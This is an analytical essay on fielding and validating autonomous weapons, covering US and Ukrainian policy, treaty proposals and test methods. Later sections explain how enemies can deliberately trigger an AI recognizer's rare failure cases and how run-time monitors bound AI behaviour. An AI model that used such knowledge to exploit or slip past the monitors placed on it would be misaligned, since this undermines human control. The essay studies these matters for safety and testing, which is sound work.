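Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as assuming that speed and safety can be "parallel processes rather than sequential gates". Under the older approach, a weapon waits for test evidence before moving ahead, whereas parallel testing lets it move ahead while the evidence accumulates. The approaches differ most when a test is late or gives a bad result, because somebody then has to decide whether waiting is an "unnecessary" barrier, a term the memorandum does not define.

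The new Autonomous Warfare Command applies the same thinking to how the forces are organized. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026, and said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt". He wants to link soldiers with engineers and entrepreneurs in fast cycles of change, and to move money and decisions closer to frontline units (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two days later, a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would "not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

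A team called Project Agincourt is setting up the command. Hegseth took the name from the 1415 battle in which English archers with cheap longbows beat a larger, armored French army, and he compared the bows to mass-produced drones. The command's approved mission statement does not mention testing, but it includes "winning the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy should have to spend more to stop a weapon than its owner spends to build it. This makes the fourth step of the argument official policy.

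A memo of November 30 sets the latest deadlines, as Vincent reports:

- by December 4, guidance to the forces and instructions to the services on careers in robotics;
- by December 31, talks with Congress about the command's buying powers;
- by January 7, 2027, a nominee for commander;
- by October 1, 2027, a command that can begin operations.

Creating the command requires legislation, but the memo adds that if Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

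Ukraine's reasoning only partly applies to a country at peace. Until a war starts, few people die because of delay, and there is no combat to learn from. The United States can send weapons to Ukraine, as Grynkewich recommends, but success at finding trucks in Ukrainian fields does not prove that a drone can find ships in the Pacific. Low price is also a limited argument for fielding drones early, because it does not reduce the harm to people they hit by mistake. If an army buys a hundred thousand cheap drones and one in a hundred attacks the wrong target, it should expect a thousand wrong attacks.

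### Combat as an experiment

Critics can object that an army learns less from combat than it thinks. Hits may rise after a software update because the update worked, because the enemy ran short of jammers, or because the army gave the new version to its best pilots. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported that successful strikes with AI guidance grew tenfold between the start of 2026 and September. It did not report the number of launches. Launching ten times as many drones could have produced the same increase without any improvement in the guidance.

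Lost drones make combat success rates harder to measure. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and sees 40 hit and 10 miss, while the other 50 disappear. The success rate among the observed flights is 80 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent, depending on what the missing drones did. Many of them probably disappeared where the jamming was worst, so the observed flights are not a representative sample. The images collected for training probably underrepresent those areas too.

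Harm to civilians is harder still to count. A unit can rarely visit the place it struck behind enemy lines, and it has little reason to look for mistakes. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that its detection software finds 70 percent of enemy targets, but gives no rate of false alarms. On a road with ten military trucks and a hundred civilian vehicles, software that found seven of the trucks and mistook 5 percent of the civilian vehicles for targets would mark twelve vehicles, five of them civilian. The September guidance test did not address this problem, since the published scenario had an armored vehicle as the target and included no civilian vehicles.

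The ministry answers that a human still decides whether to strike. This is a reasonable safeguard when an operator marks one vehicle on a clear picture, but it protects less when the decision is to send a drone to search an area.

Supporters can also reply that a range is a poor experiment in its own way, because it gives precise answers about an enemy who may have changed. Combat at least produces a lot of evidence. DELTA records more than 6,600 hits on enemy targets a day, according to the same ministry, so an army that kept good records could compare two versions of a drone in days or weeks, before either became obsolete. Good records would need to include:

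- every launch, with the software version, place, weather, jamming and the operator's instructions, so that hits have a denominator;
- lost drones as unknown results, with a second drone watching a sample of attacks to estimate what the others did;
- a fair comparison, in which chance decides whether a drone in a given unit carries the old software or the new;
- the civilian vehicles that the software saw and left alone, as well as those it marked;
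- reports of civilian harm from hospitals, local officials and aid groups, matched to the times and places of attacks.

Someone outside the unit and the company should hold these records and have the power to ground any version whose errors exceed a preset limit. Ukraine's funding rule makes this more important, because manufacturers whose sales depend on battlefield results have a reason to prefer records that count hits. The database of failures and near misses proposed in the US Senate's draft defense bill would supply part of the data needed, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of launches.

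Most of this is feasible for drones that attack near the front, where other drones are usually watching. It is much harder for attacks deep in enemy territory, where no observer may be present and the enemy controls the hospitals. For those attacks, an army can learn more about whether a drone spares buses on a test range, where testers can drive the same bus past it a hundred times and count how often it attacks.

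## The case for limiting the weapons by agreement

Supporters of an agreement think an army can't solve the problem by deciding alone whether to test its weapons fully or field them early, because one side's haste gives the other a reason to hurry. Suppose two rival armies are developing truck-hunting drones, and each has six months of tests left. One hears that the other may field its drone next month and cuts its own tests short. The other notices and does the same. Neither has gained a lead, and both now have drones that may mistake buses for trucks and attack them.

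Two governments can end up in an arms race that neither wants. Dan Weld, a professor at the University of Washington, describes how in Conn's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (2017), an article for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. He says that it takes two to race, and that each side can claim it is only making its weapons more accurate and the other should relax.

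People who accept this premise disagree about the remedy. Some want states to keep the weapons but test them carefully and stop alarming one another. Others want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest.

### Restraint without a ban

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues for restraint in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which requires abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more comparable rivals, caused by the competition between them. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget, and concludes that military AI spending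 was far too small to count as an arms race.

The figure is old, and it was never a good test because it gives AI's share of the budget in one year, whereas Wallace's definition concerns growth. The Pentagon could have doubled its AI spending without raising its total budget by even 1 percent. A state that hurries by skipping tests may also save money, so spending totals might not show the kind of race that matters for validation.

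Even a mistaken belief in a race can do harm, so Scharre's main worry does not depend on the spending figures. He describes the competition as a security dilemma that could leave everyone worse off in two ways. Armies could automate more and more decisions to keep up with the enemy's speed, until people lose control of the fighting. They could also enter a "race to the bottom" on safety, fielding weapons before they have finished testing them.

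He thinks armies are prone to this partly because they are used to accidents, which caused nearly a third of American service members' deaths between 2006 and 2020. Moreover, nobody knows a new technology's accident rate until tests reveal it, and an organization under pressure may convince itself that the risk is low.

His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The example shows that haste can lead a military to skip tests it needs. But the program manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the example doesn't show that competition between states has the same effect.

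A military program slowed by bureaucracy can still rush the stage where testing matters most. Scharre gives the example of the F-35 fighter, which took 25 years to go from initial concept to first deployment, yet went into production before its first test flight.

He recommends that states:

- improve their own testing, and keep effective human control over combat operations;
- tell rivals how they test, without giving away technical details;
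- send a costly signal by spending visibly on safety research and test facilities;
- stop talking about an "AI arms race";
- explore joint declarations, codes of conduct and other confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding.

Regan and Davidovic give similar advice. Scharre admits that Russia and China may not cooperate in good faith. Even then, the United States can improve its own tests, which he considers a military strength in the long run. This makes his proposal hard for a rival to exploit, but if the rival refuses to cooperate, little of the proposal remains beyond the case for full testing.

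Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, also propose limits short of a ban. They would prefer that nobody had developed autonomous weapons, but think it is probably too late for a full ban because the major powers have already committed to the weapons. They want international standards for how much autonomy is acceptable, public reports on what the weapons can do and where armies have used them, and a significant human presence on the battlefield.

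Their reasons differ from Scharre's. They fear that a government will start wars more readily if machines do the fighting, since fewer of its own soldiers will die. Better testing does not reduce this danger, and may increase it by making the weapons more useful.

### Banning weapons that nobody can predict

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps its victims, has asked states for limits on autonomous weapons since 2015. In May 2021 it went further and called for a treaty. The ICRC (2021) proposed three rules:

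- a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people;
- limits on all the others, covering their targets, the area, duration and scale of their use, the presence of civilians, and human supervision.

The ban on unpredictable weapons bears most directly on testing, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains the reasoning. The law of war already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot direct them at a specific military target or cannot limit their effects as the law requires. Unlike a soldier with a rifle, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, so she has to judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in its operating area and for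 as long as it is active. She can't do this without knowing what will trigger a strike. The ICRC calls the use of a weapon that nobody can understand or predict "tantamount to blind firing". A lawyer reviewing whether the weapon is lawful also needs to know what will trigger a strike.

On this reasoning, a military that cannot validate a weapon cannot lawfully use it. As with the ban on indiscriminate attacks, neither an emergency nor the enemy's carelessness is an excuse. If nobody could have predicted what the drone would hit, a lucky hit on a truck doesn't make the weapon lawful.

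How much the rule would ban depends on how predictable a weapon must be. Suppose thousands of trials show that the truck-hunting drone mistakes one bus in a thousand for a truck, but the engineers cannot explain why it makes any particular mistake. The ICRC asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty" and expects users to know the risk of error, so this drone might pass. But the ICRC also lists weapons that use machine learning among those likely to be too unpredictable, and it doubts that a commander who has only probabilities could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm.

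Under a strict reading, the rule would ban nearly every weapon that uses a trained image recognizer, however well tested. Under a looser reading, it would ban only weapons without enough test evidence, and states would then argue about what "sufficiently" means, much as Americans can argue about "sufficient confidence" in their own directive. The looser reading seems better for validation because it gives states a reason to test.

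### What better tests would not fix

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, even if they are predictable. Such a weapon attacks whatever matches its target profile, a stored pattern of features such as shape, heat or movement. But a soldier may surrender or be wounded at any moment, and a civilian may take part in the fighting and then stop. The ICRC doubts that a profile could capture these changes. It also has an ethical objection that a lower error rate does not resolve. It believes people should make decisions about killing because they can take responsibility and can choose to show restraint.

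Opponents of a ban reply that the weapons can become intelligent enough to comply with the law, according to Klare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (2019). Some also expect them to comply better than people do. The ICRC answers that we should compare people using weapons on targets they have chosen with people using weapons that choose the targets for them, and that autonomy makes attacks less precise. The claim about precision seems too strong as a generalization. If jamming has cut the radio link to a drone, the commander's alternative to letting it choose targets may be to shell a road with artillery, which could harm more civilians than a well-tested drone would.

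Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, criticizes the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 for not banning any autonomous weapon outright and for still allowing the senior review to be waived. Under the 2012 version, testing was supposed to "ensure" that weapons were robust. The 2023 version replaced this with "sufficient confidence", which Human Rights Watch considers weaker. It also notes that in 2019, seven years after the first version, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review.

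Its complaint that the new definition of an unintended engagement covers only attacks on the wrong target is less convincing, because the definition also includes excessive civilian damage.

Human Rights Watch would ban weapons that by their nature work without "meaningful human control", as well as those that target people. A weapon could therefore be predictable enough to satisfy the ICRC's first rule and still be banned under this proposal. Human Rights Watch renewed the call for a treaty in November 2026 in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Later that month, states gave an expert group two years to draft an agreement but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

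### Stopping the spread

Conn, writing for the Future of Life Institute, reports the fear that countries with lower safety standards could pull ahead, and warns that without adequate safeguards the weapons could more easily reach terrorists, dictators and reckless states. Toby Walsh, a professor who led a 2015 open letter calling for a ban, expected armies to begin with "stupid AI" that could not tell fighters from civilians and that others could hack. If the major powers do not develop the weapons, others will have fewer designs to buy, steal or copy.

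Exports also create a testing problem, because a foreign buyer will probably use the weapon outside the conditions in which the seller tested it. Human Rights Watch objects that the American directive permits foreign sales under existing export rules, after which the United States no longer has exclusive control of the weapons.

Autonomous weapons may have spread too far to stop. Simmons-Edler and colleagues count at least 24 models of loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it) in 16 countries. They think worldwide availability is inevitable and attempts to restrict AI hardware and software are futile. Their evidence is strong that a treaty cannot keep simple versions out of every army, but weaker on whether a treaty could slow the spread of more capable ones.

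### Who the rules would bind

Critics object that a treaty would restrain only the states that keep their promises. A careful army would give up its truck-hunting drones, while a careless enemy could refuse to sign, or sign and ignore the treaty. The treaty would then remove the better-tested weapons from the battlefield and leave the poorly tested ones. The ICRC acknowledges a similar problem with anti-personnel mines, which military powers are reluctant to give up before their potential adversaries do.

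One reply is that rules also affect exporters, suppliers and allies. A state outside the treaty may still need parts from companies inside it, or want to fight alongside allies that have joined. Russia's Lancet attack drone, for example, tracks targets with a computing module from the American company Nvidia, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues. The example suggests that Western suppliers have some leverage over Russian weapons, but it also shows how easily a small commercial part can evade the rules.

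The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is better evidence that a treaty can help even if some countries don't join. The United States, Russia and China never did, yet the ICRC reports a vast decrease in mine victims since the ban. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left it since 2025 because they see Russia as a threat.

Supporters also point out that states have kept some bans without full checks on compliance. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has no inspection system, yet the ICRC counts it among the most successful weapons bans. But the ICRC attributes that success to the fact that no army had yet fielded the weapons, and armies have already fielded some autonomous weapons.

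It may still be partly true of autonomous weapons that target people. In 2021 the ICRC knew of none in use apart from mines. In 2024 Simmons-Edler and colleagues described the Turkish Kargu-2, which can pick out individuals by facial recognition, and at least 14 other models whose specifications suggest that they can attack people autonomously. Governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used these autonomous modes in combat. An early ban on these weapons therefore looks more achievable than one on drones that hunt trucks, but it is becoming harder to achieve.

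Scharre's proposals largely avoid the objection. A state that tests its weapons well has not disarmed itself, even if its rival breaks every promise.

### Weapons that defend

A broad ban could also lead to deaths by prohibiting defensive weapons. Ships and bases already use guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, since a person would often react too slowly. Scharre proposes no ban, so this objection does not apply to his argument. He accepts automation for this kind of local defense and worries only about its expansion into other parts of war.

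Supporters of a treaty answer that they would restrict these weapons, not prohibit them. The ICRC modeled its limits partly on how armies already use such guns. Most of the guns attack only military objects, under supervision, in places without civilians. Human Rights Watch grants that exempting local defense from senior review, as the United States does, "may be legitimate".

This answer works well for a warship at sea but less well for a city under attack by drones. An operator selects each incoming drone that Ukraine's interceptors attack, so the interceptors fall outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. But an interceptor that patrolled over Kyiv and chose its own targets would count as one, and the ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to places where no civilians are present. Read literally, that rule would forbid the interceptor where it could save the most people.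 A treaty could exempt weapons that attack only missiles and uncrewed aircraft, but someone would still have to show that the interceptor can tell an attack drone from a medical helicopter.

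## How much tests can show about an autonomous weapon

All three answers require a way to find out how often a weapon attacks the wrong thing. The obvious way is to test it many times and count the mistakes. This works better than one might expect on a quiet test range, but the count can be badly misleading in a war.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each time soldiers use the truck-hunting drone, it has the same chance p of an unintended engagement. The chance that it makes no mistake in one use is 1 − p, and the chance that it makes none in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run is unlikely if p is large, so testers look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

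(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3, or:

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The 95 percent means that a weapon with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of completing all n trials without a failure.

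An army that accepts one unintended engagement per 1,000 uses of the drone therefore needs about 3,000 trials without one. If it accepts only one per 10,000 uses, it needs about 30,000. At 20 flights a day, 3,000 trials would take five months and 30,000 would take about four years.

Testers can accept a weapon that fails a trial, but they then need more trials to reach the same confidence. The last column of the table gives the chance that a drone with half the permitted error rate would pass.

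| Failures tolerated | Trials for 1 in 1,000 | Trials for 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a drone twice as good as required passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 105,000 | 57% |

A test plan that allows no failures needs the fewest trials, but it would have a nearly four-in-five chance of rejecting a drone with half the failure rate the army allows. Very short tests, on the other hand, can pass poor systems. In Ukraine's guidance test, which required two hits in three attempts, a module that hit only 14 percent of the time would have had a one-in-twenty chance of passing.

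Engineers in other fields did this calculation earlier, for much stricter limits on failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would fail on average once in ten billion hours, so testers running a single copy should expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

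Butler and Finelli also examined the shortcut of tracking how reliability improves as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolating. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent over six corrections. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise finds that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

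*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, is the standard reference on testing self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars were no worse than those drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same cars.

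The drone is an easier case, because an army may accept a far higher error rate than an airline or a car company. Three thousand flights of a cheap drone are expensive but possible, so the arithmetic alone does not make validation hopeless. But the arithmetic relies on assumptions that hold poorly on a test range and even less well in a war.

### When a trial does not count

Repeated passes over the same bus provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. If the drone's mistakes depend mainly on the type of bus, 3,000 passes over 30 types provide little more evidence than 30 trials. Even if the drone attacks no buses in those passes, it might still attack one in ten of all bus types.

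Each trial also has to include the opportunities for error that a real mission would. If the drone normally flies past 50 civilian vehicles on each mission, a limit of one wrong attack in 1,000 missions allows it one mistake in 50,000 vehicles. Three thousand flights over an empty desert road would show almost nothing about whether the drone meets that limit.

With most machines, engineers can infer performance under conditions between those they have tested. For example, a beam that holds ten tons will hold seven. They can't rely on such inferences with learned software, since a recognizer that works at noon and at night may fail at dusk. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that "black box" components, whose inner workings testers cannot interpret, have unknown performance in untested scenarios. Good scores on the recognizer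 alone may not help either, since CNAS (2025), Scharre's think tank, points out that technical measures may not reflect how a system performs in operations.

Even tests of conventional equipment often fall short of realistic conditions. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) evaluated the testing of 26 systems of all kinds in fiscal year 2025 and judged it fully adequate for 16, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Its reasons for the other ten included test articles that differed from fielded equipment and ranges that could not reproduce realistic operations.

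A campaign of 3,000 flights takes five months, but Ukrainian makers often update their drones every three months. An army that restarted the count after each update would never finish. It would also have to restart if the drone dived on a bus in flight 2,500 and engineers corrected the software, because the earlier flights tested the old version. Modular testing can keep some of the evidence valid, but retraining the recognizer changes the part that most needs testing.

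### When the enemy chooses the conditions

Software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli observe that a program gives either a right or a wrong answer for each input, and that its failures look random only because its inputs arrive at random. A self-driving car gets such inputs from weather and traffic, but an enemy supplies some of a weapon's inputs and has a strong reason to choose ones that cause failures.

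Suppose 2 percent of the vehicles on the test range appear in some awkward way, and the drone gets half of those wrong and all the others right. Its failure rate is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 percent. The enemy then learns what the awkward case is and makes 40 percent of encounters look like it. The failure rate rises to 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent, although the software has not changed and the testers did nothing wrong. More trials of the same kind would only have measured the 1 percent more precisely.

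The rule of three has the same weakness. A clean run of 3,000 trials limits the product of how often a hard case comes up and how often the drone fails when it does. The drone might fail every time in a case that comes up less than once in 1,000 trials. That would be acceptable on a peaceful road. Against an enemy who can produce the case at will, its rarity in trials no longer offers any protection, and testers need to know how often the drone fails when the case occurs.

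An enemy can't always exploit a drone's weakness, because it has to discover the weakness first, and the trick must cost less than the damage it prevents. The drone's owner may also notice a run of failures and respond. But the enemy needs only one weakness that is cheap to exploit, while the testers have to look for all of them. As Senator Gallego warned, an enemy may even want the weapon to attack civilians.

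The Pentagon guidebook recommends adversarial testing, in which a team tries to make the weapon fail and reports the worst cases it can produce, however rarely they would occur naturally. Engineers can learn from any failure the team finds, but if it finds none, the army knows only that a team with that much skill, time and equipment found none. An enemy may find failures the team missed, since it may have years to look and wreckage from hundreds of drones to study.

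A good opposing team also needs realistic equipment. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the chapter on ranges in DOT&E's report, calls for more full-size mock-ups of enemy vehicles, with the coatings, camouflage and decoys enemy crews typically use. It adds that rival powers are developing weapons faster than American testers can build validated models of them.

### Simulation and its own validation

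DOT&E considers simulation unavoidable because testing every combat scenario live is "simply not feasible". It wants the Pentagon to invest in a synthetic range for autonomous systems, where the weapon's actual software, or the computer it runs on, would operate in a simulated battlefield.

A million simulated attacks measure the drone's error rate in the simulated world precisely. But if the simulated snow reflects light differently from real snow, every snowy run contains the same mistake, and running more of them doesn't help. Comparing the simulation with live flights can reveal the mistake.

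The rule of three applies to that comparison too. If the simulator correctly predicts the outcome of 100 live flights, it could still be wrong about up to 3 percent of flights, which is 30 times the error rate the army wants to rule out. Testers can learn more from each flight by comparing measurements instead of outcomes, such as the distance at which the recognizer first detects a truck. This makes it practical to validate the simulator for common conditions, but its accuracy in rare ones remains uncertain.

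In fiscal 2025, DOT&E approved 87 test plans and 28 broader test strategies. It rejected only two documents, both because the programs had too few resources to validate their simulations. Validation is especially weak for jamming. Recent electronic warfare programs for ships had only two enemy threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated.

GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, wants testers to work in repeated cycles and use digital twins, which are detailed computer models that engineers keep matched to the real system. Engineers would use each live flight of the drone to correct the simulator as well as test the weapon. But every correction raises doubts about results from the simulator's earlier version.

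### Failures that nobody predicted

A simulator contains only what its designers thought to include. The best public evidence of how much they miss comes from self-driving cars, because American companies must report crashes to a regulator, while armies rarely publish their failures. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026), an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, draws lessons from crashes in California in 2023.

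| Cause of crash | Share | Did designers anticipate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection (the car brakes for something that isn't there) | 50% | No |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | No |
| Missed detection | 10% | Yes |
| Bad plan, though the car sensed its surroundings correctly | 7% | Yes |

By this account, the designers had anticipated the causes of only about a sixth of the crashes. The other causes emerged once the cars were on real roads. In the largest category, other vehicles hit the cars from behind, and Cummings infers that the cars had braked suddenly for obstacles that did not exist. She notes that rear-end collisions make up only about 30 percent of crashes among human drivers. These shares do not measure how often the cars crash per mile.

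In San Francisco in 2023, a self-driving car from the company Cruise failed in a way that few test plans would have listed. Another car knocked a pedestrian into its path. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it, where it had no sensors. Its software no longer registered her, so it pulled over to the curb and dragged her about 20 feet. A drone tracking a truck might make a similar error if the truck passed behind some trees and a bus came out on the other side.

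False detections are probably more dangerous in weapons than in cars. A car that detects something that isn't there brakes, which is usually the cautious response, but an armed drone that detects a truck that isn't there attacks. Self-driving companies also rely on remote operators to help when a car cannot work out what to do, as Cummings points out, but an operator cannot help a drone whose communications are jammed.

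She concludes that no AI system built from data can mature through simulation alone, and wants countries to jointly build physical test ranges for AI and agree on specific test protocols. She opposes a ban as impractical because the same AI has many civilian uses. She also argues against generative AI in weapons, partly based on tests of GPT-4, a 2023 model that current systems far outperform. Her lessons from the roads do not depend on that argument.

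Supporters of early fielding could cite the same crash data, since the surprises appeared in real use rather than on test tracks. But software can be tested in real surroundings without acting on its own, as in the shadow tests that Davidovic and Regan describe.

### Choosing which conditions to test

Testers can learn more from a given number of flights by planning which conditions to combine, a method called design of experiments. Five conditions with four settings each, such as light, weather, road surface, type of vehicle and jamming, give 4⁵, or 1,024, possible combinations. A well-chosen set of 16 flights includes every pair of settings from two different conditions, such as snow with strong jamming, or a bus at dusk.

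If a single condition or a pair of conditions reliably causes a failure, the 16 flights will reveal it. They can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a bus in snow at dusk, because they include only a quarter of the three-way combinations. They also give no useful error rate. A drone that fails one time in ten under some pair of conditions will usually pass the single flight that includes that pair.

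DOT&E recommends this approach and statistical methods for combining results from separate tests. The approach helps most with gaps that testers could have found on a checklist. In fiscal 2025 the office often gave plans only conditional approval, and a common concern was poor coverage of the environments where troops would use a system, including arctic and tropical ones. But someone still has to choose the five conditions, and the flights won't test for netting, however they are arranged, if nobody thinks of it.

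### Proofs about small networks

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, including inputs that nobody has tried. A toy recognizer might give each object a score of 3a − 2b, where a measures how much the object looks like a truck and b how much it looks like a bus, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and permit an attack only if the score is above 1. If a is below 0.3, the score must be less than 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0 = 0.9, so the recognizer will never permit an attack on that object, which no number of trials could establish.

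Real neural networks chain together many sums of this kind, and a common design turns every negative result into zero. Each neuron is then either on or off, so a network of 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, a number with 91 digits. Proof software can rule out most of these patterns in large groups. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University used such software to prove safety properties of prototype networks of this size, designed to help drones avoid midair collisions.

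Those networks had only five inputs, including the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft, whereas a camera image has hundreds of thousands. More computing power reduces that difficulty. But engineers also have to state mathematically what they want to prove, and more computing power does not help with that. They can express "do not advise a turn toward a nearby aircraft" as ranges of distances and angles, but they cannot express "do not attack a bus" mathematically, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a bus.

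Engineers can instead start with one photograph of a bus and prove that the recognizer's answer stays the same if every pixel gets up to 1 percent brighter or darker. The proof covers only slight changes to that photograph, not a different bus or the same bus from the side. For the drone, proofs are more useful outside the recognizer, for example to show that the drone's ordinary software can always break off an attack.

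### Monitors, and the X-62A

In run-time assurance, engineers place a simple monitor between a weapon's complex software and its controls, and verify the monitor thoroughly. The monitor takes over when the weapon is about to break a safety limit, so engineers no longer have to show that the complex software is always right. For example, if a monitor shuts a drone down after ten minutes, and the drone can fly no faster than 100 kilometers an hour, it cannot get more than about 17 kilometers from its launch point in still air. This limit holds whatever the recognizer does, and jamming cannot stop the monitor's timer.

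The monitor can also enforce some of the limits of the weapon's operating envelope. If testers flew the drone only in daylight, a light sensor and a few lines of code can prevent attacks after dark, when the test results no longer apply. But no simple monitor can check the choice of target, because it would have to tell a truck from a bus more reliably than the weapon's own recognizer does.

The X-62A, an experimental American jet, shows how a test team can use such limits. It is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and pilots stay on board to keep the tests safe, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. In 2023, AI software flew it in a practice dogfight against a piloted F-16 as part of a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The next year it carried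 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, through maneuvers at more than 550 miles an hour, according to Copp's *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (2024).

Later work turned toward combat. In a project called Have Remy, Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Test Pilot School flew an AI agent that maneuvered to evade missiles. Army Recognition reports that students at the school took part throughout, from defining the threat to judging how the agent behaved.

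In April 2026 the school ran two test campaigns in parallel. According to ExecutiveGov, one focused on safety protocols, and together they were meant to show that the jet could follow an AI's commands without exceeding limits set by its users. The team also installed an outside developer's agent for the first time. The work took three months, according to Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. It is probably easier to fly an unfamiliar agent so soon because the aircraft has limits and pilots can take over, so the team does not have to trust the agent to keep the jet safe.

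In the other campaign, an AI agent used live infrared sensor data to find and intercept another aircraft. It flew 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The target was a T-38 training jet, according to Ryan's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (2026).

The 27 successful intercepts are good evidence that the sensor, the agent and the controls work together in the air, which no simulation could have shown. They are too few to be more than weak evidence about reliability. Even if the agent never failed an attempt, its true failure rate could still be about 10 percent. At the same pace, 3,000 intercepts would take nearly 900 flights. The number of intercepts also doesn't show how often the agent would choose the wrong aircraft in a crowded sky.

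Tests would accumulate faster with more aircraft. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 with a person supervising. The jet is one of a group of ordinary fighters converted for autonomy tests under a program called VENOM. The Air Force plans to use the X-62A alongside them once that plane has a better radar and more computing power. The Air Force has received more than 30 proposals for X-62A experiments in fiscal 2027 and 2028, though it had planned to pick three.

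The truck-hunting drone could have the same kind of limits, but it could not carry the pilots. It is easier to test in one respect, because nobody dies if it crashes on an empty range. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test safety rules to this difference, which would make tests more efficient.

### Assurance arguments

None of these methods validates the drone by itself, so someone has to combine the results. An assurance argument, often called an assurance case or safety case, starts with a claim about the whole weapon and divides it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. For the drone, it might look like this:

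- **Main claim:** in daylight, on the roads where the army plans to use it, the drone makes fewer than one unintended engagement in 1,000 uses.
- **It stays inside its area and time limit.** Evidence: a proof about the monitor, and flights under jamming.
- **It breaks off when the picture is poor.** Evidence: software checks and staged failures.
- **It rarely mistakes a civilian vehicle for a truck.** Evidence: live flights, and simulations that testers have compared with them.
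- **An enemy cannot easily cause such mistakes.** Evidence: adversarial tests.
- **Soldiers launch it only in the conditions that the tests covered.** Evidence: trials with ordinary crews.

The argument shows which claims about the drone have strong evidence and which depend on somebody's judgment, though it adds no new facts. The fourth supporting claim is clearly the weakest because it depends on how hard the test team tried. Reviewers also need to consider the combined uncertainty. If the tests for each of the five supporting claims have a 5 percent chance of passing that claim when it is false, the chance of accepting at least one false claim can be as high as 25 percent.

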